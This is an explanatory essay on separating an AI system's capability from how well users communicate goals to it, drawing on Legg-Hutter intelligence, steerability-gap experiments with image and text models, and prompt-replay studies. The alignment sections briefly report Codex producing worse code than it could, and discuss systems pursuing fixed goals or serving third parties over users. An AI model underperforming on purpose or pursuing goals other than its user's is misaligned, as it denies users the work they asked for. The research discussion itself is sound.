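# Splitting the performance of a person and an AI: capability, communication of goals, and whose goals are served

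## Intelligence, controllability and effectiveness

What a person gets out of an AI system depends on how well the system can achieve goals and how well the person can communicate a goal to it. In practice the two are easy to confuse. When a chatbot gives a lawyer a useless draft, the chatbot may be incapable of writing a better one, or the lawyer may have left out a fact the draft needed, and the draft can look much the same in either case. Work on telling the two contributions apart comes from human-computer interaction, psychometrics (the study of how to measure mental traits), control theory, and the theory of what it is to be an agent with a goal.

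David Johnston raised the question for AI safety in *Change my mind*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Safety researchers want to build AI systems that can compete with unsafe ones. Johnston argued that they therefore need to know why people want a system, and that its ability to achieve goals is only part of the reason.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked participants, who stood in for early-career knowledge workers, to study a technical subject on their own, some with traditional resources and others with a large language model. The model helped on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill in eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's output predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. So of two participants with the same grades and prior knowledge, one might gain a great deal from using the model while the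 other gained nothing or even did worse.

The AI was the same, but that is not enough to attribute the difference to the person. Anand and Idan randomised access to the model but not skill in using it, so another trait that correlates with that skill may explain part of the result. Their measure also combines eliciting a good answer, which is a matter of communicating a goal, with verifying the answer, which is a part of the task that the person does.

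Other evidence suggests that performance depends partly on how well a person communicates with the AI, and that people can learn some of this skill. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) analysed more than 7,000 logged events from students doing data analysis with AI and found that students with more technical experience wrote clearer prompts. Prompts improved after a live demonstration and more time on the task, but learning to judge the output probably takes guided practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-standing users of Claude, the company's AI model, get successful responses more often. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, put the advantage at about 4 percentage points on the same task. That is a modest effect, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. People who get poor results from Claude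 may also stop using it, which would make the remaining users look skilled.

Dialect makes it harder to separate the person's contribution from the AI's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared people in the United States who used an AI agent for retail assistance, and found that success differed between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It would be odd to attribute this difference to the user, because a different model might have correctly interpreted a clear request made in the user's own dialect. How well a goal is communicated therefore depends on the particular person and system together, even where it is convenient to call it the person's contribution.

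### Intelligence without an owner for the goal

For the AI's side of the division, Johnston used the definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions and found that most share the idea of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins a good player notices the bias after some rounds and changes the guess. The universal intelligence of an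 agent is its performance over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The cap keeps the total finite without anyone having to choose how much less a later reward should count than an earlier one.
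- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

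The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that apply this principle to perform better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

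The measure favors agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well at chess and badly in nearly every other environment, so its $\Upsilon$ is very low. It scores lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nobody can calculate the exact values, because no program computes $K$ for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computation can only approach the measure in the limit, which makes it awkward to build a practical test from it.

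The formula has no term for a person. The goal is part of the environment $\mu$, because it is whatever $\mu$ rewards. Suppose two environments are alike except that one rewards curing a disease and the other rewards spreading it. Their descriptions are about equally long, so they have about equal weight, and an agent that excels in both gets credit for both. A high $\Upsilon$ means that the agent can achieve a great many goals, but $\Upsilon$ doesn't measure whether the agent will adopt its user's goal.

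Legg and Hutter considered how an agent finds out what its goal is. Building the goal in would restrict each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require more grasp of language than an arbitrary agent has. They chose to convey the goal through rewards, much as one trains a dog with treats. When discussing tests on animals, they acknowledge that this method mixes up solving the task with learning what the task is. The same is true of $\Upsilon$, so the intelligence term already includes some of the ability to pick up a goal. However, the agent learns its goal from rewards that always reflect it correctly, whereas a chatbot's user conveys a goal through a paragraph of text and perhaps a follow-up.

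### Effectiveness as a comparison

Johnston wanted a quantity closer to usefulness, and defined effectiveness by comparing two systems. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y but without X, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. If $T(X, g)$ is the time the person needs to achieve goal $g$ with system X, or infinity if they never achieve it, then X is at least as effective as Y when $T(X, g) \le T(Y, g)$ for every goal $g$.

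"Every goal" is a demanding condition. If X speeds up translation and Y speeds up debugging, neither is at least as effective as the other. In an earlier version of the post, Johnston noted that if all AI systems were narrowly specialized, none would rank above any other. He also noted that the ranking depends on the user, since a specialist might accomplish a lot with a system that a layperson can do nothing with, and said he did not know how to handle this. The uneven gains that Anand and Idan measured are an example of this difficulty.

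The phrase "without X" also leaves open what the person may use instead. Johnston's example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In that year someone with AlexNet could classify huge collections of images more accurately than someone without it, since no one could sort so many by hand. Today free tools do the job much better, so AlexNet, though unchanged, gives its owner no advantage unless those tools are ruled out. Johnston therefore tied the comparison to a base year. X is at least as "2022-effective" as Y if a person with X can do, in the same time or less, everything that the same person could do with Y and the other technology and knowledge of 2022, but without X.

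The earlier version used 2020 as the base year and explained why both kinds of comparison are worth keeping. A fixed base year suits questions about danger, because a system that enables things impossible in 2020 may be worrying even when everyone has something like it. A comparison with what is available now suits questions about which systems people will adopt. We can learn little about a system's safety from its effectiveness alone. A fixed base year works better for tools than for knowledge, because an experimenter can take a tool away from a participant but cannot make them forget a widely known scientific discovery that an AI system has made since 2022.

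### The split, and where it stops

Suppose the AI does all the work. Johnston argues that if the person could transmit a goal to the AI perfectly, success would depend entirely on the AI's ability to achieve goals, which is intelligence in the Legg-Hutter sense. Any difference between effectiveness and intelligence must therefore come from imperfect transmission. An AI system's controllability is how far a person can get it to pursue the person's goal, and effectiveness is then roughly "controllable intelligence".

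The argument holds for one goal at a time, but not for $\Upsilon$ as a whole. A person who wants a strong chess move can convey that goal to Deep Blue with no loss and get an excellent move, even though Deep Blue's universal intelligence is close to zero. The move can be excellent while the score is low because $\Upsilon$ weights goals by the simplicity of their environments, which people don't do. Controllability should therefore be paired with the AI's ability at the particular goal the person has, or at the range of goals that people actually bring.

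In this argument, controllability is also a remainder, whatever is left after accounting for ability. It can have several causes. The user may have worded the request badly, the AI may have misread a good request, or the AI may pursue something else regardless of what anyone tells it. Johnston gives an extreme example of the last cause, a highly intelligent system with one fixed goal, which is of little use to anyone with a different goal. He remarked that theorists had done a lot of work on intelligence and, as far as he knew, much less on controllability. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, similarly notes that there is no agreed way to measure how much an AI system behaves like the genies of folklore, which grant a wish as worded whether or not it was wise. Later experiments do measure the size of this remainder as the steerability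 gap, which is the difference between the best result the AI can produce and the result the user gets from it.

In many cases the person carries out steps that the AI cannot. Johnston left open how, or whether, one could then divide the performance of the combined system (the person and the AI considered as one unit) into intelligence and controllability. For example, a user who spots and corrects a wrong figure in the AI's answer has neither communicated a goal nor made the AI more able.

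He considered asking whether the combined system can achieve a third party's goals, which he called second-order control. This led him to the other question of what goal a combined system has when its AI is not perfectly aligned with its user. Legg and Hutter's formula can treat a person and an AI together as the agent $\pi$, since they place no restriction on what the agent is and even mention a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. But if the person and the AI pursue slightly different goals, a low score could mean either that the pair is weak or that it is strong but directs some of its effort at another goal.

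### Two other ways to divide the problem

Alignment researchers have divided performance differently. Jan Leike's *What is the alignment problem?* separates capability (whether the AI system could do the intended task) from alignment (whether it does the task as well as it could). A system that fails at the task always lacks capability, alignment, or both. Leike admits that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A customer service representative who does not answer a question may not know the answer, or their employer may have told them not to give it. To show misalignment, one has to prove that the system could have done the task it failed to do.

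Leike points to an attempt at such a proof in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the programming model Codex. Under the paper's definitions, a model is capable of a task if, for instance, someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt or by training it further on far less data than it was originally trained on. A model is misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of producing the preferred output and of telling which of the two the user prefers. Codex gave some reason for concern about misalignment. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, the model wrote worse code than it was capable of. This gap grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

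These tests can be applied to a skilled and an unskilled user of the same model. The skilled user's success proves that the model was capable. If the unskilled user's request contained enough information for the model to infer what they wanted, and it still gave them something worse, the fault is misalignment. If the request was too vague for any reader to infer this, the tests do not establish misalignment, and on Leike's division the failure has to count as a lack of capability, in effect an inability to guess. That seems strained when the request left out the essential fact, and Johnston's scheme accommodates this kind of failure more naturally.

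The other division goes back to a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who does their best but sometimes makes mistakes. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, described this as splitting the problem into motivation (whether the AI is trying to do what we want) and competence (whether it is able to). On this view, an AI that tries to do what its user wants but misunderstands them is well motivated but not competent enough.

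Commenters on the essay doubted that the division is so clear. One discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act and infers what the person values. If its assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it, and the commenter asked whether it would still be trying to do what the person wants. Another objected that the division treats urgent work, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, as a matter of competence, which makes it look less urgent. A commenter who defended the division thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values. The objector agreed, but replied that actually helping seemed much harder.

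| Division | Assigned to the AI | Assigned to the person | Where a clear request that the AI misreads belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston: intelligence and controllability | Ability to achieve the goal it receives | Getting the goal across | Controllability |
| Leike: capability and alignment | Whether it could do the task, and whether it does the task as well as it could | The intention that fixes the task | Alignment if the AI could have read it correctly, otherwise capability |
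| Christiano and Shah: motivation and competence | Whether it tries to do what the person wants, and whether it is able to | Having the wants | Competence |

The last column shows that the disagreement is about more than vocabulary, since the same misreading falls into three different categories. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Christiano wanted to isolate the part of the problem he considered urgent, whereas Johnston wanted to predict which systems people would choose. The user's trouble in conveying a goal matters to that prediction, whatever causes the trouble.

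All three divisions also measure the AI against the person using it. A reader who commented on Leike's post objected that one should first ask whose intentions a system was designed to serve. Leike's everyday examples of misalignment include promotional emails that nobody signed up for and the advertisement that plays before a music video. The reader argued that these systems are perfectly aligned, but to someone other than the person watching.

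## When the AI does all the work

Johnston argues that when a person supplies only a goal and the AI carries out every step, any shortfall from what the AI could have achieved comes from imperfect transmission of the goal. This holds only if "transmission" covers more than communication, because an AI could understand exactly what its user wants and still do something else, which better wording wouldn't fix. Johnston also assumes that the person has a definite goal before they start, and some of the evidence from image generation casts doubt on that.

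### Three ways for transmission to fail

The person may word the request badly. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a coding assistant to write a TODO app without specifying the programming language, the platform or the features. Older software left less room for this mistake because the user chose a specific operation, such as deleting a word. With a generative model, the user describes an outcome and the model works out the operations. Menus and icons also show people what a program can do, but a chatbot's text box shows very little, so some bad wording is the fault of the interface.

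The AI may also misread a complete request. Terry and colleagues suggest that the assistant first reply with its own specification, for instance one describing an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. The user can then catch both omissions and misreadings before the assistant writes any code.

How well a person words a prompt is hard to separate from how well the model interprets it, because each depends on the other. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that users do not know how the model interprets prompts, and that the system lacks information about what the user intends. Whether a prompt is well worded therefore depends on the model it is written for.

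Finally, the AI may understand the goal but not pursue it. Johnston's system, which has one fixed goal, is an example, and perhaps so is Codex when it writes worse code after buggy prompts. A poor result could also come from misreading the goal, so distinguishing the two requires evidence that the AI could tell which output the user would prefer.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

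Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, turned the division into a formula. They wrote it for generative models, which produce things such as images or text, and it needs six symbols:

- $X$ is the set of all conceivable outputs, for example all possible images.
- $m$ is the model, and $S_m \subseteq X$ is its producible set, meaning every output it can generate.
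- $r$ is the user's reward function, which gives each output a number for how well it serves the user's goal.
- $h(m,r)$ is the output that a person with reward function $r$ actually obtains from model $m$. It always belongs to $S_m$.
- $r_A^*$ is the highest reward that any output in a set $A$ earns. So $r_X^*$ is the reward of the best conceivable output, and $r_{S_m}^*$ is the reward of the best output the model can produce.

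The user's total shortfall is $r_X^* - r(h(m,r))$. Subtracting $r_{S_m}^*$ and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the shortfall in two:

$$r_X^* - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{\left(r_X^* - r_{S_m}^*\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r_{S_m}^* - r(h(m,r))\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Neither part can be negative, because the model's best output cannot be better than the best conceivable output, and the user cannot get an output better than the model's best.

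For example, a biologist wants a drawing of a cell for a lecture and scores drawings from 0 to 10. The best drawing the model could make would score 8, because the model always gets some labels wrong. The drawing the biologist gets scores 5. The table compares this case with two variations, one in which the biologist switches to a better model and one in which a colleague with the same goal uses the old model.

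| Case | Best conceivable | Best producible | Obtained | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist, old model | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Biologist, better model | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Colleague, old model | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The better model doesn't help the biologist, because the steerability gap grows by as much as the producibility gap shrinks. The colleague's result shows that the steerability gap depends on who uses the model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat $h$ as an aggregate over users to keep the notation simple.

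Johnston's argument is a special case of the formula. If the person steers perfectly, the steerability gap is zero and the whole shortfall depends on the model and the goal. If the person steers imperfectly, they might get arbitrarily bad results even from a model that can produce everything anyone could want. The formula also avoids a difficulty with Legg and Hutter's measure because it averages the gaps over the goals people bring instead of weighting goals by simplicity.

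However, producibility is not quite the same as ability. A language model usually chooses each word at random in proportion to its estimated probability, so it has a tiny chance of writing almost any text, including a proof far beyond its ability. If we take "every output it can generate" literally, the model's producibility gap is close to zero and its inability to find proofs counts as poor steerability. A user could also paste in a finished proof and ask the model to repeat it, but then the user would have done the work. For the split to be useful, $S_m$ has to include only outputs that the model generates fairly readily from requests that do not already contain the answer.

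### Asking people to reproduce an output

To measure the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues sampled an output from a model, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to get the same model to produce it again. This gives the participant an induced goal, meaning one that the experimenter supplies so that success has a known target. The method avoids two requirements of a direct measurement, which are knowing what a user wants and searching everything the model can produce for the output that fits best.

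Call the sampled output $x_g$, and let $d(x_g, x)$ be the distance between it and another output $x$, as other people judge it. The participant's reward function is then

$$r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$$

The highest possible reward is 0, which only a perfect match receives. The model has already produced $x_g$, so the best producible output also receives 0. The producibility gap is therefore $0 - 0 = 0$, and any distance between the target and the participant's result is the steerability gap.

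The main study covered ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers made 554 goal images by giving the models captions from an existing dataset. Each of the 277 participants could see the goal image while writing prompts and had five attempts to match it, and could look at each result before revising. Separate raters then judged the 2,770 resulting images.

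The raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory. They would have been very unsatisfied with 27% of them and very satisfied with only 10%. Larger models within a family did only slightly better than smaller ones.

Practice over the five attempts helped little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash, which also had the highest similarity ratings overall.

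Even that improvement may have come partly from having several tries. To check, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of the participants' first prompts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write variations without seeing the goal image or any result. They used DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to match human judgments of similarity, to measure how much closer the best image from each set of attempts was to the goal than the first image. GPT-4o's rewrites achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when it made as many as they did, and 87% when it made 20.

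This suggests that participants learned little about how to communicate with the model. But the blind rewrites were not random. GPT-4o was told to make the descriptions more detailed, and adding detail may help almost any first prompt. The 52% is better read as the share of the improvement that required no information about the goal beyond the first prompt.

The same researchers ran a smaller study on five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote a news headline in a distinctive style, and participants tried to get it to reproduce that version from the original. The study had 62 participants and 118 headlines. Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The last attempt beat the first about half the time, no better than chance.

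In one example, the original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before, and the target was a mock-academic version about the "artistic evolution" of a *Sopranos* star's offspring. The participant's first attempt produced a headline that used the phrase "artistic evolution" and framed the story as a critical examination. The participant then asked for something artier, and later for plainer words. After four revisions, most of the academic tone was gone.

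Participants could not use words that appeared only in the target headline. Without this rule, they could have asked the model to repeat the target, so the rule leaves the work to the AI. It also makes the task harder than ordinary use, where people can say what they want in any words.

The image study has a similar complication. Most of these models start from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives different images with different seeds. The participants did not know the seed behind the goal image. In an additional survey, Vafa and colleagues let people choose seeds and found no significant change, but choosing among billions of seeds helps people little if they don't know the right one. Rerunning the goal image's original prompt with new seeds would give a fairer baseline than a perfect match, because it would show how much the results usually differ from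 the goal image even with the same prompt.

### How much of the gap is misreading

The producibility gap was zero, so the poor results cannot be explained by the models being unable to make the images. The gap does not show whether the participants described the images badly or the models misread good descriptions. To find out, Vafa and colleagues showed raters a participant's prompt beside two images, the goal and the one the model had made from that prompt, and asked which the prompt described better. They define prompt-output misalignment as the share of cases in which raters chose the goal image.

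If a model rendered every prompt faithfully, its image would fit the prompt at least as well as the goal image does. Raters would then prefer the goal image about half the time if the two fit equally well, and less often otherwise. The average for first prompts was 54%, so in more than half of cases the participant's words described the image they wanted better than the image they got. It seems wrong to put all the blame on the wording in those cases, because the model was able to produce the goal image.

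The average rose to 62% for fifth prompts. People's descriptions might have improved while the models failed to keep up, but the standard errors are 6 or 7 percentage points, so the rise could be noise. The measure also counts how often a prompt describes the goal better than the result does, not by how much. A better description can still leave out half of what matters, so the 54% does not mean that misreading accounts for 54% of the steerability gap.

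Another way to isolate the model's contribution is to generate prompts from a fixed template instead of having a person write them. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts according to such prompts, which included requests to make a text slightly more formal. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The source text, the goal and the result are then points in the same space, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the result.

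They then separated two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality is the fraction of the actual change that went in directions the user didn't request. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and length, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 at the same length. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, since the model fell a quarter short of the requested change. Orthogonality is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.71$, because the text's length increased as much as its difficulty.

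That is about as much unrequested change as Chang and colleagues found in practice. The best model on this measure, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at making the requested change the right size, but they still made many unrequested changes. Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

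When Chang and colleagues took many attempts from the same model and kept the one closest to the goal, the error fell substantially. As before, this means the model could produce better rewrites than the ordinary prompt drew out of it. A person's clumsy wording cannot explain the gap, since the prompts came from a template. Chang and colleagues also scored the results in steps as coarse as the words "slightly" and "much", so that the vagueness of those words would not count as error.

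Misreading may not explain it either. A model may correctly interpret a request for a harder text and still make the text more formal, because difficulty and formality tend to go together in its training data. Chang and colleagues suspect this kind of entanglement. It looks more like clumsiness than misunderstanding, and it doesn't fit neatly under the user's wording, the model's reading of it, or the model's unwillingness to pursue the goal.

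### Why perfect steerability can be worthless

A model that draws the same cat whatever the prompt has only one member in its producible set, so every user gets the best output it can produce and the steerability gap is zero. If the biologist would give the cat 1 out of 10 as a drawing of a cell, the producibility gap is 9. Vafa and colleagues use the single-output model to explain why nobody should optimize steerability alone.

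The cat model resembles a system that pursues one fixed goal and does the same thing whatever anyone asks. Johnston would call such a system intelligent and uncontrollable, but the formula rates it as perfectly steerable and poor at producing. The two classifications agree only if the producible set includes what the system could do after further training, as the Codex paper's definition of capability allows, as well as what a prompt can elicit.

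Vafa and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off by restricting one version of Stable Diffusion to one, two or three seeds and comparing it with the default of more than four billion. With fewer seeds, participants came closer to their goal images. To measure range, the researchers searched for the closest match each restricted version could make to images from unrelated models, and the matches were worse with fewer seeds. But improving the model can widen its range without reducing users' control. DALL-E 3 was no harder to steer than the less sophisticated DALL-E 2.

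### Choosing instead of describing

If the problem is communicating goals to the model, a better way to communicate them should improve results without changing what the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some participants rewrote their prompts as before. Others wrote one prompt and then, in each later round, either picked one of two suggested variations on their current image or kept that image.

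The system made the suggestions by mixing the noise behind the current image with fresh noise. The more fresh noise it added, the more the new image differed from the current one. In one version the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to set the amount for each round. They trained it on a simulated user who always picked the image closest to the goal, but the system itself never had access to the goal.

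| Method | Average gain, captioned images | Average gain, tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing images, random suggestions | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing images, trained suggestions | 0.053 | 0.072 |

The gains are increases in DreamSim similarity between the first and last image. Choosing among images more than doubled the gain from rewriting prompts, but only with trained suggestions. The advantage was somewhat larger for the tile patterns, which are abstract designs that are hard to put into words. The exact ratios are uncertain because the standard errors for rewriting prompts are about 40% and 50% of the gains. DreamSim was used both to train and to score the suggestions, which may inflate the trained version's scores.

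Even so, the experiment supports Johnston's reasoning, because the model stayed the same and people got closer to their goals when they had another way to express them. These figures come from a March 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Vafa and colleagues again report a more than twofold improvement from choosing images.

### Goals that people bring themselves

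Reproducing an image is an unusually strict goal, since only one image satisfies it completely. Someone who wants clip art for a presentation would probably accept any of thousands of images. So the fact that 60% of reproductions were unsatisfactory doesn't show how often people fail to get what they want in everyday use.

Wen and colleagues studied goals that people chose for themselves. Their system asks questions and offers pictures as answers. Someone who requests an app icon for hiking might see mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, and pick the mountains. The system adds the choice to a list of requirements, uses a language model to estimate what else the person may want, and selects the next question to reduce its uncertainty the most. In a study, 128 participants rated the results 19.8% closer to their intentions than those from writing prompts by hand. Nobody knows the best image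 the model could have produced for goals of this kind, so the remaining shortfall could belong to either gap.

The questions also helped some participants discover preferences they could not put into words at first. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people generating 3D environments from text, also found that users develop their intentions while finding out what the system can do. This is a problem for Johnston's argument and the formula, which both need a goal that exists before the person starts. If the goal changes along the way, a final image far from the first idea may still be a success. An induced goal avoids this problem in the experiment, but not in ordinary use.

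The models that Vafa and colleagues tested are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat of their test on 2026 models. Some newer work suggests that the balance between misreading and wording may have shifted. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of tools for exploring textures, participants praised Google's image model Nano Banana for doing what they asked when they could say clearly what they wanted. When they couldn't, they struggled, and some felt that prompting "can only express what is already in my head". These comments don't measure either gap, though.

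In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), people also steered by choice, guiding an image model toward a target picture by choosing among images. Their choices brought the model's output closer to the target than two automatic similarity measures did, even though the measures had direct access to the target. This took 50 rounds, ten times as many attempts as Vafa and colleagues gave their participants.

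## How much of an improvement belongs to the model and how much to the user

When people get better results after a company releases a better model, the improvement may come from the model or from changes in how people write prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by replaying old prompts on the new model. The improvement with unchanged prompts is the model effect, and any further improvement from new prompts is the prompting effect.

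### The replay experiment

In December 2023, the researchers asked people to copy a target picture, such as a stock photo or an abstract painting, by writing prompts for an image model. They randomly assigned each person one of 15 pictures and one of three systems: DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting participants' prompts without showing them the changes. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

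The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts 24% longer, and the extra words seem to have been description rather than padding, since the proportion of nouns and adjectives hardly changed.

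The researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table gives the average similarity for each combination, relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Whose prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users' | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users' | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced an improvement of 0.0084. This model effect is 51% of the total improvement, and the prompting effect is the other 49%.

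The estimate of "about half" is imprecise. The p-value for the prompting effect is 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. The model effect is more certain because its estimate compares the same prompts on two models, whereas the estimate of the prompting effect compares prompts by different people. The split also depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) reported a split of 54% to 45% with DreamSim, the similarity measure that Vafa and colleagues used. The split was 43% to 56% when they standardised the CLIP scores within each picture and attempt.

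The prompting effect is the difference between a group that practised on DALL-E 3 and a group that practised on DALL-E 2, and no participant switched models. Someone with long-standing habits from DALL-E 2 might adapt to DALL-E 3 more slowly, or not at all.

Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, leaving people whose prompts were rewritten only 0.0069 ahead of the DALL-E 2 group. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning slightly, which doesn't help someone trying to copy a particular picture. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off for the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, so the researchers put a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 to leave it alone. GPT-4 still altered 59% of that group's prompts, though usually more lightly than in the other group. The 58% therefore compares heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, and the model effect includes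 the effect of some of GPT-4's changes as well as that of DALL-E 3.

### Looser goals and newer models

In a second experiment in mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues gave 1,857 people the same image systems and asked them to design a logo from a short written brief. One brief described a family brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a quality score for each logo.

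This time the model effect accounted for 92.7% of the gain and the prompting effect for 7.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about a quarter longer, but the longer prompts barely improved the logos. Automatic rewriting did no detectable harm.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the goal, since copying a picture has one right answer and designing a logo has many. The form of the instructions may also have contributed, because participants could paste a written brief into the prompt but had to put a picture into words themselves. The scores are also less trustworthy for logos. Human judges often disagreed with each other on a sample of pairs, so the researchers had no stable human standard for checking the language model.

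David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* that "we need to be constantly updating the way we interact with the models". The copying experiment supports this advice much better than the logo experiment.

Both experiments used image models that are now old. Some newer work also moves prompts between models, but the prompts come from engineers or optimisation software, so it doesn't measure how ordinary users adapt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving an application from the language model Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic adaptation produced prompts clearly better than the old one, so the prompting effect was close to zero.

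*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points to stronger dependence on the model. The researchers optimised prompts for each of 11 language models, then tried them on the others in a task that involved judging whether one statement follows from another. On average, a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the receiving model's usual prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) likewise argues, based on developers' prompting guides, that prompts need to change as models do. These findings are compatible if a prompt tuned to one model's particular mistakes transfers badly while a clear general-purpose prompt transfers well.

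### Does a better model make people try harder?

Jahani and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of the user's choice. The quality of the result is

$$Q(\theta, s, x) = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

- $\theta$ is the AI model's capacity to turn prompts into accurate outputs, between 0 and 1.
- $s$ is the user's skill at prompting, also between 0 and 1.
- $x$ is the effort that the user puts into writing and refining prompts.

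Quality rises with effort but never reaches 1, and each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort costs the user $k$ per unit, so they choose $x$ to maximise $Q - kx$. One more unit of effort adds $\theta s e^{-\theta s x}$ to quality, and the user stops when this has fallen to $k$. Provided $\theta s > k$, the optimal effort and the resulting quality are

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s} \ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right), \qquad Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

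The 2025 version of the paper claimed that $x^*$ rises with $\theta$, so that a better model encourages people to put in more effort. Differentiating shows that this is only sometimes true:

$$\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1 - \ln(\theta s / k)}{\theta^2 s}$$

This is positive only while $\theta s$ is below $e$ times $k$, or about $2.72k$. Above that point, a better model makes people try less hard, because they are already close to the maximum and can get there with less work.

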